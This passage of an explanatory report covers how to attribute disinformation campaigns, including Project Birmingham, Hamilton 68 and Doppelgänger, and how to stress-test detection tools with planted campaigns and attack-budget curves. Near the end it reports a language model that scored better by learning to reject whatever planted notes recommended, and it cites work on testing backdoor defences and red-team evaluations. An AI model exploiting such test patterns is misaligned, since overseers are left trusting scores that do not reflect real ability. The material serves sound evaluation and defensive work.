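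BuzzFeed News also obtained the report, which further claimed that the project had tied the botnet to Moore's digital director to make it look as if he had bought the accounts. The report claimed an "enormous effect" on Republican turnout but gave no relevant data. The person who supplied it to BuzzFeed News thought some of its claims of influence were overblown.

Reporters confirmed parts of the story. About $100,000 came from Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, through an organisation run by Mikey Dickerson, a former Obama administration official. The operators ran a Facebook page posing as conservative Alabamians. Mac Watson, a patio supplier standing as a write-in candidate, told the Times that the page had endorsed and advised him, that his Twitter following had jumped from about 100 to about 10,000, and that the page had disappeared the day after the vote. Craig Timberg of the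 Washington Post describes tweets with Cyrillic characters that hinted at Russian support for Moore in Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *How 'Project Birmingham' Spread Misinformation In The 2017 Alabama Senate Election*. Facebook suspended five accounts.

Nobody established who had bought Moore's followers. According to the Times, the internal report did not say whether the project had bought them, and BuzzFeed News could not determine what part the project had played. The operators may have created the botnet, or they may have noticed it, drawn attention to it and later claimed credit for it. They had donors to impress, so their report is weak evidence that they created it.

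The participants' accounts conflict. Jonathon Morgan, chief executive of the cybersecurity firm New Knowledge, admitted creating a misleading Facebook page and spending less than $10 on retweets, which he called a small experiment designed to have almost no impact. He said the botnet ruse "does not ring a bell" and that others had written the report. Hoffman apologised and said he had not known about the project. According to Timberg, Dickerson also said he had not known what was going on, but BuzzFeed News reported that he had helped present the results at a private meeting in September 2018. Timberg found the denials very hard to reconcile. There is no evidence that Jones knew of the project.

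The effect on the election was probably small. The project's budget was about 0.2% of the $51 million spent on the race. Watson received only a few hundred of the more than 22,800 write-in votes, and many of the others went to well-known politicians, football coaches and Jesus Christ. The write-in total was slightly larger than Jones's margin, but that is weak evidence that the fake page gave him the victory.

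A tool that examined Moore's followers in 2017 could have correctly reported that thousands were fake and looked Russian. That finding would not have shown that Russia ran the accounts or that Moore's campaign wanted them, and the suggestion about his campaign was the one that could lose him votes.

### The dispute over Hamilton 68

Morgan had also worked on Hamilton 68, a public dashboard that tracked which topics and links were popular among about 600 Twitter accounts. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund, ran it from August 2017 to December 2018 as a guide to Russian influence operations. Journalists often cited it when reporting that "Russian bots" were pushing a hashtag.

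The list of accounts was secret, but Twitter's staff reconstructed it from the dashboard's requests for data. In January 2023 the journalist Matt Taibbi published some of their internal emails in *Move Over, Jayson Blair* (twitterfiles, 2023). The staff had concluded that the accounts were "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots". Yoel Roth, a senior Twitter executive, objected that real people had been labelled Russian stooges "without evidence or recourse", and recommended telling the Alliance that Twitter would publish the list if the Alliance didn't. Colleagues urged caution, and Twitter never published it. The John Locke Foundation, a conservative think tank relaying Taibbi's findings, reports that the list contained 644 accounts, 36 of them registered in Russia.

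Taibbi called the dashboard a scam. The Alliance for Securing Democracy replied that it had never claimed to be tracking only Russian bots. The team had looked for networks that engaged with content from Russian media and influence operations, and an algorithm had picked the most influential accounts in those networks. In its published explanations, the Alliance said that the accounts included bots, trolls and real users, and that many of the accounts were not in Russia. It says it repeatedly corrected reporters who misused the data, and that it kept the list of accounts secret to protect the account holders from harassment. It also points out that some of the supposedly ordinary people Taibbi named had contributed to the Russian broadcaster RT or worked for outlets that Russian state media often shared.

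Much of this is compatible, because Twitter's staff asked whether the accounts were Russian or automated, while the Alliance had selected them for what they shared. The figure of 36 doesn't establish who ran the accounts, since an operator can register an account through another country. The emails are a selection, and Taibbi notes that a third party carried out the searches and that material may be missing.

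The more serious weakness was that popular hashtags on the dashboard were easy to misinterpret. Suppose 600 accounts often share a foreign broadcaster's articles, and one morning 150 of them post about the Aldmouth reservoir, making it their top topic. If 50,000 accounts are discussing the reservoir, those 150 make up 0.3% of them, and most may be residents who like the broadcaster. A headline about foreign-linked accounts pushing the story would be accurate in a narrow sense but badly misleading.

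Something similar happened with #ReleaseTheMemo, a 2018 campaign to publish a Republican memo about the Trump–Russia investigation. The Alliance defends the dashboard by citing data Twitter released later, which includes over 5,000 mentions of the hashtag by accounts Twitter linked to foreign operations. But at the time, the Alliance itself concluded that Russian-linked accounts were probably "a very, very small percentage" of the total.

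The makers published a lot about the method's limits, so the evidence does not show that they set out to deceive anyone. But the dashboard could not support many of the stories written from it. The team had not reviewed every account individually, outsiders could not check the list, and the people on it could not object. The dashboard's successor, Hamilton 2.0, avoided these problems by following only openly official and state-backed accounts, which the Alliance could name. It can no longer add new posts from X, which cut off its access in July 2023.

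### Campaigns that benefit from exposure

An attacker may want an analyst to find a campaign and overstate it. Facebook, now Meta, calls one version of this perception hacking. Axios' *Facebook warns of "perception hacks" undermining trust in democracy* (2020) describes an Iranian network with government ties that Facebook removed shortly before the US election. The FBI had found people connected with the network claiming to have interfered in the vote. American officials also said Iranian operators had used publicly available voter records to email Americans, claiming to have hacked the election.

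Nathaniel Gleicher, then Facebook's head of security policy, explained that as hidden networks became harder to maintain, operators tried "to create the perception that they're more impactful than they in fact are". This requires little more than a boast and somebody to repeat it. *Meta cracks down on cyberespionage, warns of 'perception hacking'* (Peterson, 2022) reports that Meta was still warning about the tactic before the 2022 midterm elections. An analyst who reports "Iranian hackers claim to have altered votes" spreads the operators' message, even if the analyst adds in the next paragraph that there is no evidence for it. It is better to begin with the state of the voting system and mention the boast afterwards.

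The Social Design Agency, the Russian contractor whose plans for AI-readable encyclopedias leaked in 2026, seems to have gained from exposure in another way. With a partner firm, it ran Doppelgänger, a campaign that since 2022 has copied the websites of news outlets such as *Der Spiegel* and the *Washington Post* and placed a false story on each copy. In 2024 an anonymous source gave about 3,000 of the agency's files to the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and Delfi Estonia. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, read the files and discussed them in *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024).

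Rid found that the agency boasted in some of its reports about being exposed in the West before giving any figures on what it had done. One spreadsheet listed 163 press reports about its work. The first sentence of a promotional video for the Russian presidential administration mentioned the exposure and the name Doppelgänger. Rid concludes that the agency's most important audience was its client in the Kremlin and that anxious Western coverage gave the campaign its biggest boost. He says exposure could end an operation like this during the Cold War, but Doppelgänger's operators grew stronger each time they were exposed.

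*Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025), based on more than 3,000 leaked documents, similarly concludes that observers overestimated the campaign's impact and that the agency exploited countermeasures to strengthen its position. The two studies are not fully independent, since both rely on leaked files from the same agency. The files are probably authentic, as some overlap with exhibits in an FBI affidavit, but they show what the agency told its client more clearly than whether the client paid more because of it.

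Rid said he could not reach even moderate confidence about where the leak came from. Information about American victims seemed to have been removed from the agency's files, which would fit an American intelligence operation, but the agency's security was so poor that others could have got in. He also declined to treat the agency's claims of credit as proof that it had done what it claimed, because its internal records were so shallow.

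A campaign's goals don't show what it achieved. *'Engineering Human Souls'*, by pdjukes, cites a document that defined success in Germany as the far-right party AfD polling at 20%. A party can reach 20% for many reasons, so a contractor with that goal could claim credit for a result it didn't cause. The article also describes leaked plans for false-flag vandalism and a Paris operation in which severed pigs' heads appeared outside mosques. Provocations like these are hard for a tool to handle because genuine people then post about a real event, and an analysis of their accounts finds nothing wrong.

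Analysts still have reason to publish. Platforms need evidence before they remove a network, and governments need it for sanctions. Colley reports that after the EU banned RT in March 2022, visits to its site from search engines fell by 100% and visits from social media by 70%. RT later got around some of the restrictions with copies of its site, which took time and money. For campaigns with little reach, Colley suggests asking whether private diplomacy or covert disruption would do more good than publicity. Analysts who publish can state the campaign's actual reach in the first sentence and give the campaign a case number instead of a memorable name.

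### Writing the finding

Attribution should start with a list of rival explanations. For a suspicious network, these might include a foreign state, a commercial operator, enthusiastic supporters, a false flag, and a contractor trying to appear productive. The analyst then asks how likely each piece of evidence would be under each explanation. Evidence that fits all of them equally well should not raise confidence in any of them, however much of it there is.

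Grading a source separately from its information also helps. The Admiralty code, which many military intelligence services use, rates the source's reliability from A to E and the information's credibility from 1 to 5, with F and 6 for when these can't be judged. The Project Birmingham report shows why one grade is not enough. Its writers had direct knowledge but a motive to boast, so they might be rated C, "fairly reliable". Their account of helping Watson could get a 2, "probably true", because Watson confirmed much of it. The botnet claim might get a 3, "possibly true", and the claim of an "enormous effect" on turnout no better than a 4, "doubtful".

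The report should then state how confident the analyst is in each conclusion. Microsoft borrows its definitions from US intelligence agencies:

- High confidence generally means that the information is of high quality or that the question allows a solid judgement. The judgement can still be wrong.
- Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for more.
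- Low confidence generally means that the information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated.

These levels describe the evidence, whereas "probably" describes how likely a conclusion is. An analyst can have low confidence that a state is probably responsible. Given Microsoft's definition, such a finding is a reason to keep investigating, but rarely a good reason to name the state in public. Even a high-confidence conclusion can be imprecise. Smith and colleagues attributed one campaign about corruption to Russia with high confidence, but placed the state's role somewhere between "state-shaped" and "state-coordinated".

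Impact needs its own measure, separate from the number of posts. The Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published in 2020, has six categories based on how far a campaign travels:

1. It stays in one community on one platform.
2. It reaches several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading beyond one community on each.
3. It spreads between communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media pick it up.
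5. A celebrity or another very prominent person amplifies it.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or to calls for violence.

The Operation Overload video that Elon Musk reposted would be in category five, although most of that campaign's posts found almost no real audience. The scale is useful because buying a million views from bots does not raise a campaign's category. It can still mislead, because one careless newspaper can lift a weak campaign to category four, as an attacker may well intend. Analysts should therefore record articles that exposed the campaign separately from those that repeated its claims as true.

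A high category also doesn't show that anybody changed their mind. A second secret project in Alabama created Dry Alabama, a Facebook page on which Democrats posed as Baptists who wanted Moore elected and alcohol banned. The aim was to frighten moderate Republicans away from him. One of the organisers told the Times that the operation's posts got 4.6 million views and 97,000 engagements. Elizabeth BeShears, a Republican consultant, saw an advertisement for the page and assumed it had reached her by mistake. She was the kind of voter it was meant for, and she voted for Jones, but she did so because she already disliked Moore.

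For Aldmouth, the summary of a careful report might look like this:

| Question | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is the claim true? | No. The council signed a ten-year maintenance contract and still owns the reservoir. | High |
| Are accounts coordinated? | About 60 accounts probably post under common direction. Another 40 may belong to them or to residents who copied their text. | Moderate |
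| Who runs them? | Unknown. A foreign state and a local group posing as one both fit the evidence. | No attribution |
| How far did it spread? | Category four. A local radio programme repeated the claim once and corrected it the next day. | High |
| Did it change opinions? | Unknown. Nobody surveyed residents before and after. | No finding |

Two of the five answers are "unknown", which may disappoint an editor. But the table is much harder to turn into a headline about a foreign plot than a single sentence combining all five answers would be.

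Anyone whose account is listed in a report should be able to ask for a review by someone other than the original analyst. If the review finds that the account was wrongly listed, the publisher should correct the report, record the date of the change, and tell the newspapers and customers that used the finding. It should also correct the account's label in any training data.

### How much to publish

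Outsiders can check a finding only if they can see the data, but publishing the data also reveals it to the operators. The case for openness is becoming stronger because attributions increasingly have legal consequences. Smith and colleagues expect organisations connected to Russia's influence apparatus to challenge regulators' decisions and account removals in court, where a tool's unexplained score would be a weak defence. Hybrid CoE, a European centre for countering hybrid threats, quotes Pamment and Smith's call for "information-sharing, transparency, and honesty" among those who investigate these operations.

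Some published details help a campaign's operators. If a publisher reveals that all sixty accounts made the same spelling mistake, the operators can fix it in minutes. If it reveals that the accounts had no history before May, they have to buy old accounts or wait for new ones to age. A publisher can therefore describe the signals that are hard to change and hold back the easy ones while those still help analysts find new accounts. It should set a date for releasing the rest, because secrecy can also shield a bad method from criticism.

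Privacy is another reason not to publish everything, particularly when a list of accounts might include genuine people. The Hamilton 68 team kept its list completely secret, but it could have let independent reviewers read a random sample of the accounts in confidence. A sample of fifty would have been enough to estimate roughly how many belonged to identifiable people, and the team could have published the estimate beside every chart. Pamment and Smith's framework allows another compromise, in which the publisher states what kinds of evidence and sources it has without giving details. Readers can then at least tell whether an accusation rests on payment records or only on who would benefit.

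### Who gains from an alarming result

The Social Design Agency wanted its campaigns to look powerful, and people who sell protection against such campaigns have a similar interest. Rid describes a feedback loop in which fear of influence operations attracts more contractors to the business, which makes the threat more real. New Knowledge was selling companies protection from disinformation while its chief executive was trying out the tactics in Alabama.

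A client whose new logo has failed would rather hear that bots were behind the criticism than that its customers disliked the logo. Such incentives make the lack of published error rates more worrying, though they don't prove that the Cracker Barrel estimates were too high.

Selective publication can exaggerate a problem even when every analysis is honest. Suppose a firm monitors 40 quiet conversations, each with 5% fake accounts, and its estimates have a standard error of three percentage points. If it publishes only the highest of the 40 estimates, that figure will on average be between 11% and 12%, more than double the true share. A buyer should ask how many conversations the firm examined and what it found in the ones it did not publicise.

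Public bodies face similar pressures. Colley observes that government departments need evidence to compete for funding, and this favours results that are easy to count, such as removed accounts. He compares this to the American army in Vietnam, which counted enemies killed and concluded that it was winning. A team that reports 10,000 removals may have done less good than one that found a campaign early, saw that it had no audience, and left it alone.

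Governments may also look harder for some culprits than for others. In Taiwan, the opposition KMT accuses the government of hypocrisy for acting against Chinese interference but not against American influence. Colley adds that Taiwan's main parties are themselves accused of using fake accounts and paid users. In those circumstances, an accurate finding about China can look partisan, especially if its publisher has never investigated anyone else.

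Contracts can remove some of these incentives. A client can pay a fixed fee whatever the result, agree before the analysis begins on the threshold for calling an account fake, and give the vendor the right to publish a finding that there was no campaign. Reports should name the client and the funder. If the Aldmouth council pays for the investigation into the reservoir rumour, residents ought to know that before they read claims that some of their accounts are bots.

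## Testing a tool before relying on it

A contract can also require a test. A vendor's accuracy figure may come entirely from posts that nobody wrote to mislead the tool, so the test needs people who try to change its verdicts. It has six steps:

1. Write down the decision that the tool will inform.
2. Write down what an attacker would want and how much they could spend.
3. Plant invented campaigns in a private copy of real data.
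4. Let the testers change their attacks after seeing how the tool responds.
5. Measure the damage at several budgets.
6. Repair the tool and attack it again.

### The decision and the attacker

Suppose the Aldmouth newspaper wants to know whether fake accounts are behind the reservoir protest. If an editor uses the tool only to choose which accounts to read first, wrongly flagging a resident wastes a few minutes. If the paper prints the tool's estimate of how many protesters are fake, the same kind of mistake could discredit a real protest. The editor should therefore decide before the test what error rate is acceptable for the planned use, such as wrongly flagging no more than 1% of genuine residents.

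The plan should then describe an attacker. One might be a supporter of the council who wants the protest to look like a foreign operation and can run 50 accounts for a fortnight. The tool needs a separate test against people trying to keep a campaign hidden, since the two attackers call for different thresholds. The plan should also say what the attacker can see and how many attempts they get, because testers who choose the number of attempts afterwards can always find one at which the tool passes.

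### Planting campaigns in a private copy

Archives of exposed campaigns contain only the accounts that somebody caught, whereas testers who plant a campaign themselves, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis did for TeleTwin, know every account in it. The planted posts should stay in the private copy of the data and should concern invented people and organisations in case it leaks.

It helps to keep a second copy of the test data without the campaign. Guo and colleagues did this with Amazon reviews. Each planted account had a twin in the clean copy that rated the same products at the same times. Posting frequency could not separate the planted accounts from their twins, but evidence of distorted ratings could, with an AUC of 0.744. Without the twins, a detector that only flags busy accounts might have seemed to work.

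A buyer can run the tool on both copies and see which verdicts differ. The clean copy needs at least two runs, because a tool built on a language model may not give the same answer twice, as happened with some of Lu and Zhang's forecasts. The buyer could otherwise easily mistake this variation for the effect of an attack.

Planted material in a test can also help the tool find the right answer. *Zuse* (2026), which describes a language model for European languages, reports that an early version learned not to follow planted notes telling it which answer to choose. The share it followed fell from 37.6% to 0.2%, but its accuracy was 81.7% with the notes and only 75.6% without them. Every note had named a wrong answer, so the model could learn to rule out whatever a note recommended. In a later run, some notes named the right answer, and accuracy was 71.9% with notes and 75.5% without. This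 result looks worse but is more believable, because ruling out the recommended answer no longer always helped.

A disinformation test should include some planted posts that make true claims and some planted accounts that are harmless. Otherwise, a tool could score well by treating everything planted as false or hostile. If a tool does better when it is under attack than when it isn't, it has probably picked up a pattern in the test.

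Testing on a private copy can show whether a tool detects a campaign, but not how real people would react to it or how far it would spread, since nobody can believe a planted post or reply to it.

### Which genuine accounts to include

Most people post rarely, so a test that compares busy bots with randomly chosen people is too easy. In *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity*, a review of 215 studies, Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend including "active-benign" users, genuine people who post as often as bots but show no signs of coordination.

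Very active accounts can look alike by chance. Silva and colleagues calculated how similar two equally active accounts in their Cuban data would be if both had picked hashtags at random from those in use. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical similarity was about 0.2 for accounts that had used ten hashtags and above 0.9 for accounts that had used 500. A detector tested only on less active accounts could therefore do very well in testing but wrongly flag very active users, such as local reporters.

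In Aldmouth, the active controls might include councillors, reporters and the man who posts whenever a bus is late. But the definition Xiong and colleagues use leaves out genuine people who coordinate, such as the residents' group. They are among the people a tool is most likely to flag by mistake, so the test should include them as a separate group. The newspaper can confirm that they are real by phoning them, which is harder for a vendor in another country.

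### Later data, other platforms and other languages

Researchers often divide accounts at random between a training set and a test set. Accounts from one campaign can then end up in both, and a detector may recognise them by the posts they share. Xiong and colleagues warn that such overlap can inflate results, including the accuracies above 98% in some bot studies. They recommend training on older data, such as a past election, and testing on newer data, such as current discussion. They also recommend training on one platform, such as X, and testing on another, such as Mastodon.

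A buyer usually can't retrain a vendor's tool, but can ask when its training data ends and test it on posts written after that date.

The difference can be large. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) compared six published detectors on state-backed Twitter campaigns, using a measure on which guessing would score about 0.5.

| Campaigns in the test | Range of F1 scores |
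|---|---|
| Similar to those in training | 0.83–0.92 |
| Later campaigns by the same states | 0.57–0.83 |
| Campaigns by states not in training | 0.44–0.79 |
| Later campaigns by states not in training | 0.37–0.72 |

The ranking also changed. On familiar campaigns, a text-only detector narrowly beat one that examined how posts spread, but it did worse on every unfamiliar campaign. A buyer who chooses the winner of a vendor's comparison could therefore end up with the weaker tool.

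Older training data also lowered a detector's score. When trained on data from 2018 and 2019, it scored 0.55 on campaigns from 2021, compared with 0.74 when the training data included 2020. These campaigns are now more than five years old, so the drop may be larger or smaller today.

Tian and Rizoiu also found that detectors tended to do worse on groups whose posting habits differed more from those in the training data. Testers who are short of time can start with the groups that differ most.

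Test results should also be reported separately for each language. Xiong and colleagues ask for precision, true-positive rates and false-positive rates, along with tests on different scripts and on posts that mix languages. If a tool's results lack this breakdown, they count it as missing evidence. In Aldmouth, the test could include posts in which residents switch between English and Polish, since a detector trained on tidy English might flag them as unusual.

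### Why testers must be able to adapt

A defence that stops all 50 attacks on a standard list may be strong, or its developers may have adjusted it until those 50 attacks failed. The score would be the same either way. Once the defence is finished, an attacker can keep trying attacks that are not on the list.

Tests of defences often leave out the harder attacks. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers test defences against backdoors, found that only a small fraction of defences had been tested against recent attacks, and that most triggers in the tests were visible rather than stealthy. In disinformation analysis, the detectors that Tian and Rizoiu compared did much worse against simulated opponents that had adapted, and four of the six scored below chance against the hardest opponents.

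Testers should therefore have several rounds. In a black-box test, they revise their campaign between rounds using only the published verdicts and explanations. At least some testers should have had no part in building the defences. A bonus for each successful attack is worth paying, because a flat fee from the vendor gives testers little reason to keep trying.

They should also record every attempt, including those that failed. Otherwise the vendor can leave out embarrassing attacks, or the testers can report one lucky success without mentioning hundreds of failures.

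### Attack-budget curves

An attack-budget curve shows how many of a tool's verdicts change as an attacker plants more posts. Suppose two tools each classify 90 of 100 narratives correctly, so both vendors can advertise 90% accuracy. Testers then plant 10, 100 or 1,000 posts about every narrative and count how many of each tool's 90 correct verdicts become wrong.

| Planted posts per narrative | Tool A: verdicts changed | Tool A: accuracy | Tool B: verdicts changed | Tool B: accuracy |
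|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 | 90% |
| 10 | 48 | 42% | 2 | 88% |
| 100 | 70 | 20% | 11 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 81 | 9% | 50 | 40% |

If losing more than half of the correct verdicts counts as failure, Tool A fails at 10 posts and Tool B at 1,000. One person could write 10 posts in an hour, but writing 1,000 takes software, and posting them without getting suspended probably takes many accounts.

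A test at only one budget could miss this difference, because both tools fail at 1,000 posts and both might look fine at one or two. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), a paper on testing machine-learning models in general, cites earlier work showing that testing at a single attack strength can make a failed attack look like real robustness.

The number of verdicts changed per post is a useful summary only when reported with the budget. With a budget of ten posts on each of 100 narratives, or 1,000 posts in total, Tool A changes 4.8 verdicts per 100 posts and Tool B changes 0.2. At the largest budget, the figures are 0.08 and 0.05, which makes the tools look almost equally good.

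The number of posts needed to manipulate a tool also depends on how many accounts they come from. A tool that counts at most five posts per account would count only 50 of 1,000 posts from ten accounts, but all 200 posts from 200 accounts. Testers should therefore draw separate curves for posts and accounts, and a third for web pages if the tool searches for evidence.

### What a test with no failures proves

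Suppose testers make 60 independent attempts to fool a tool and none succeeds. The tool's failure rate could still be about 5%. If each attempt had a 5% chance of fooling it, the chance that all 60 would fail is:

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

A tool that fails 5% of the time would get through 60 independent trials without a failure about once in every 22 tries. By the rule of three, a quick approximation, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate after n independent trials without a failure is about 3 ÷ n, or 5% for 60 trials. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, and 0.1% takes about 3,000.

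*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this reasoning to tests of whether language models produce harmful answers. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 times has a 73% chance of giving none on a public test of 313 prompts.

Whether a 5% attack success rate is acceptable depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. With 14 independent attempts, an attacker would have a slightly better than even chance of getting a false story rated true at least once.

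The trials must also be independent. Sixty rewordings of one attack on one narrative are closer to one trial than to 60. This can make published figures hard to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined safety results from several AI companies and found that they counted different things. OpenAI's figure covered repeated runs of one task, Anthropic's covered tasks with 30 attempts each, and Google's covered tasks with 5 to 30 attempts. A 0% reported without the number of trials could also be a small failure rate rounded down.

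The rule also does not cover attacks that the testers never tried. Medical researchers face a similar problem with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects whenever a study reports none.

### Precision, false positives and recovery

An analyst who can read 20 accounts a day needs to know how many of the tool's top 20 are fake. An overall ranking score doesn't measure this, as the quiet TeleTwin campaigns showed.

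Like overall precision, precision near the top depends on how many fakes the test contains. In one dataset that Silva and colleagues used, 2,822 of the 3,272 accounts left after filtering belonged to a campaign from the United Arab Emirates. Picking 100 accounts at random would have found about 86 campaign accounts. In a Chinese dataset, where 124 of 1,230 accounts belonged to the campaign, it would have found about ten. A vendor could report 86% precision on the first dataset without detecting anything. Testers should plant fakes at about the rate they expect in use, which in Aldmouth is one account in a hundred.

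Testers should report a separate false-positive rate for each community and language, along with the number of accounts tested. If the tool flags none of 30 Polish-speaking residents, the false-positive rate for that group could still be about 10%, by the rule of three. The newspaper would need to test around 300 of them with no flags to show that the tool meets its 1% limit, and Aldmouth may not have that many. In that case, the newspaper should have a person review any flag on a Polish-speaking account.

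Time to recover runs from the first wrong verdict until the last one is corrected. Suppose a planted campaign changes 300 verdicts. The staff notice after six hours and restore an earlier version of the model in two more, but correcting the verdicts and telling customers takes another three days. The vendor might report a two-hour recovery, although the buyer had wrong information for more than three days. Qazi and colleagues used "recovery" differently for GLAD, to mean the share of lost performance that the filter restored.

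### Repairing and retesting

After a repair, the testers should repeat the attacks that worked and then look for ways around the fix. They also need to run the tool on ordinary posts again, because a defence can introduce new errors. Some of the warnings that Orenstein and Birman added to their bot detectors made the detectors misclassify genuine people.

Some planted campaigns should stay secret from the developers until the final test. Once the developers have seen a campaign, it can still show whether an old weakness has returned, but it is no longer a fair test of the repair.

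Some tools keep updating themselves on new posts, using their own verdicts as labels, so a test of one version is weak evidence of how the tool will behave a few months later. Xiong and colleagues point out that such a tool can learn from its own false positives and end up suppressing minority voices. They would rather it sent cases to a person when the data has changed a lot.

A tool needs retesting even if its maker has not deliberately changed it. All three of Orenstein and Birman's detectors did worse in a repeat of the test about six months later. It is sensible to retest after every change to the model, the instructions or the threshold, and every few months even without a change.

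### Questions for a buyer

A buyer who can't run the full test can still learn a lot by asking the vendor for documents. The answers in the right-hand column should count against a tool, though one alone may not be reason to reject it.

| Question | Answers that should count against the tool |
|---|---|
| What are its error rates on conversations like ours? | A single accuracy figure, no false-positive rate, or results only from a test set that was half fake |
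| Where do its posts and training labels come from? | "Proprietary sources", no estimate of what the sample misses, or labels that came from another detector with no human checks |
| What has changed since the last test? | No dated record of model versions, instructions and thresholds |
| Who outside the company has tested it? | Only customer testimonials, or an audit in which the vendor chose every attack |
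| What happens when the evidence is thin? | It always gives a verdict, or it records a missing answer as "not flagged" |

An audit report should state the version of the tool, who paid for the audit, the attack budgets, the number of attempts and whether the auditors could adapt their attacks. A buyer should check that the contract allows customers to publish their own test results, because a vendor that forbids this controls nearly everything the public can learn about the tool's errors.

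If there is no audit, the buyer can ask for a trial period and run a small test. It might include one planted campaign, a few dozen very active local people and one conversation that nobody would bother to manipulate. The test could reveal a high failure rate within a week, though it is too small to establish that the rate is low. If the vendor refuses to allow such a trial, that should count heavily against the tool.

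Guo and colleagues say that their method should give no score where it lacks a reliable picture of normal behaviour, and a good vendor should be equally willing to say when its tool cannot judge. But withholding verdicts can make a tool look more accurate than it is, so a buyer who asks how a tool handles thin evidence should also ask how often it gives no verdict. If a tool checks 100 claims, gives a verdict on 60 and gets 57 of those right, the vendor can advertise 95% accuracy, although the buyer got a correct verdict on only 57 of the 100 claims.

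Buyers should ask how often the tool withholds a verdict, in normal use and under attack. Testers should add a separate line to the attack-budget curve for correct verdicts that an attack changes to "not enough evidence".
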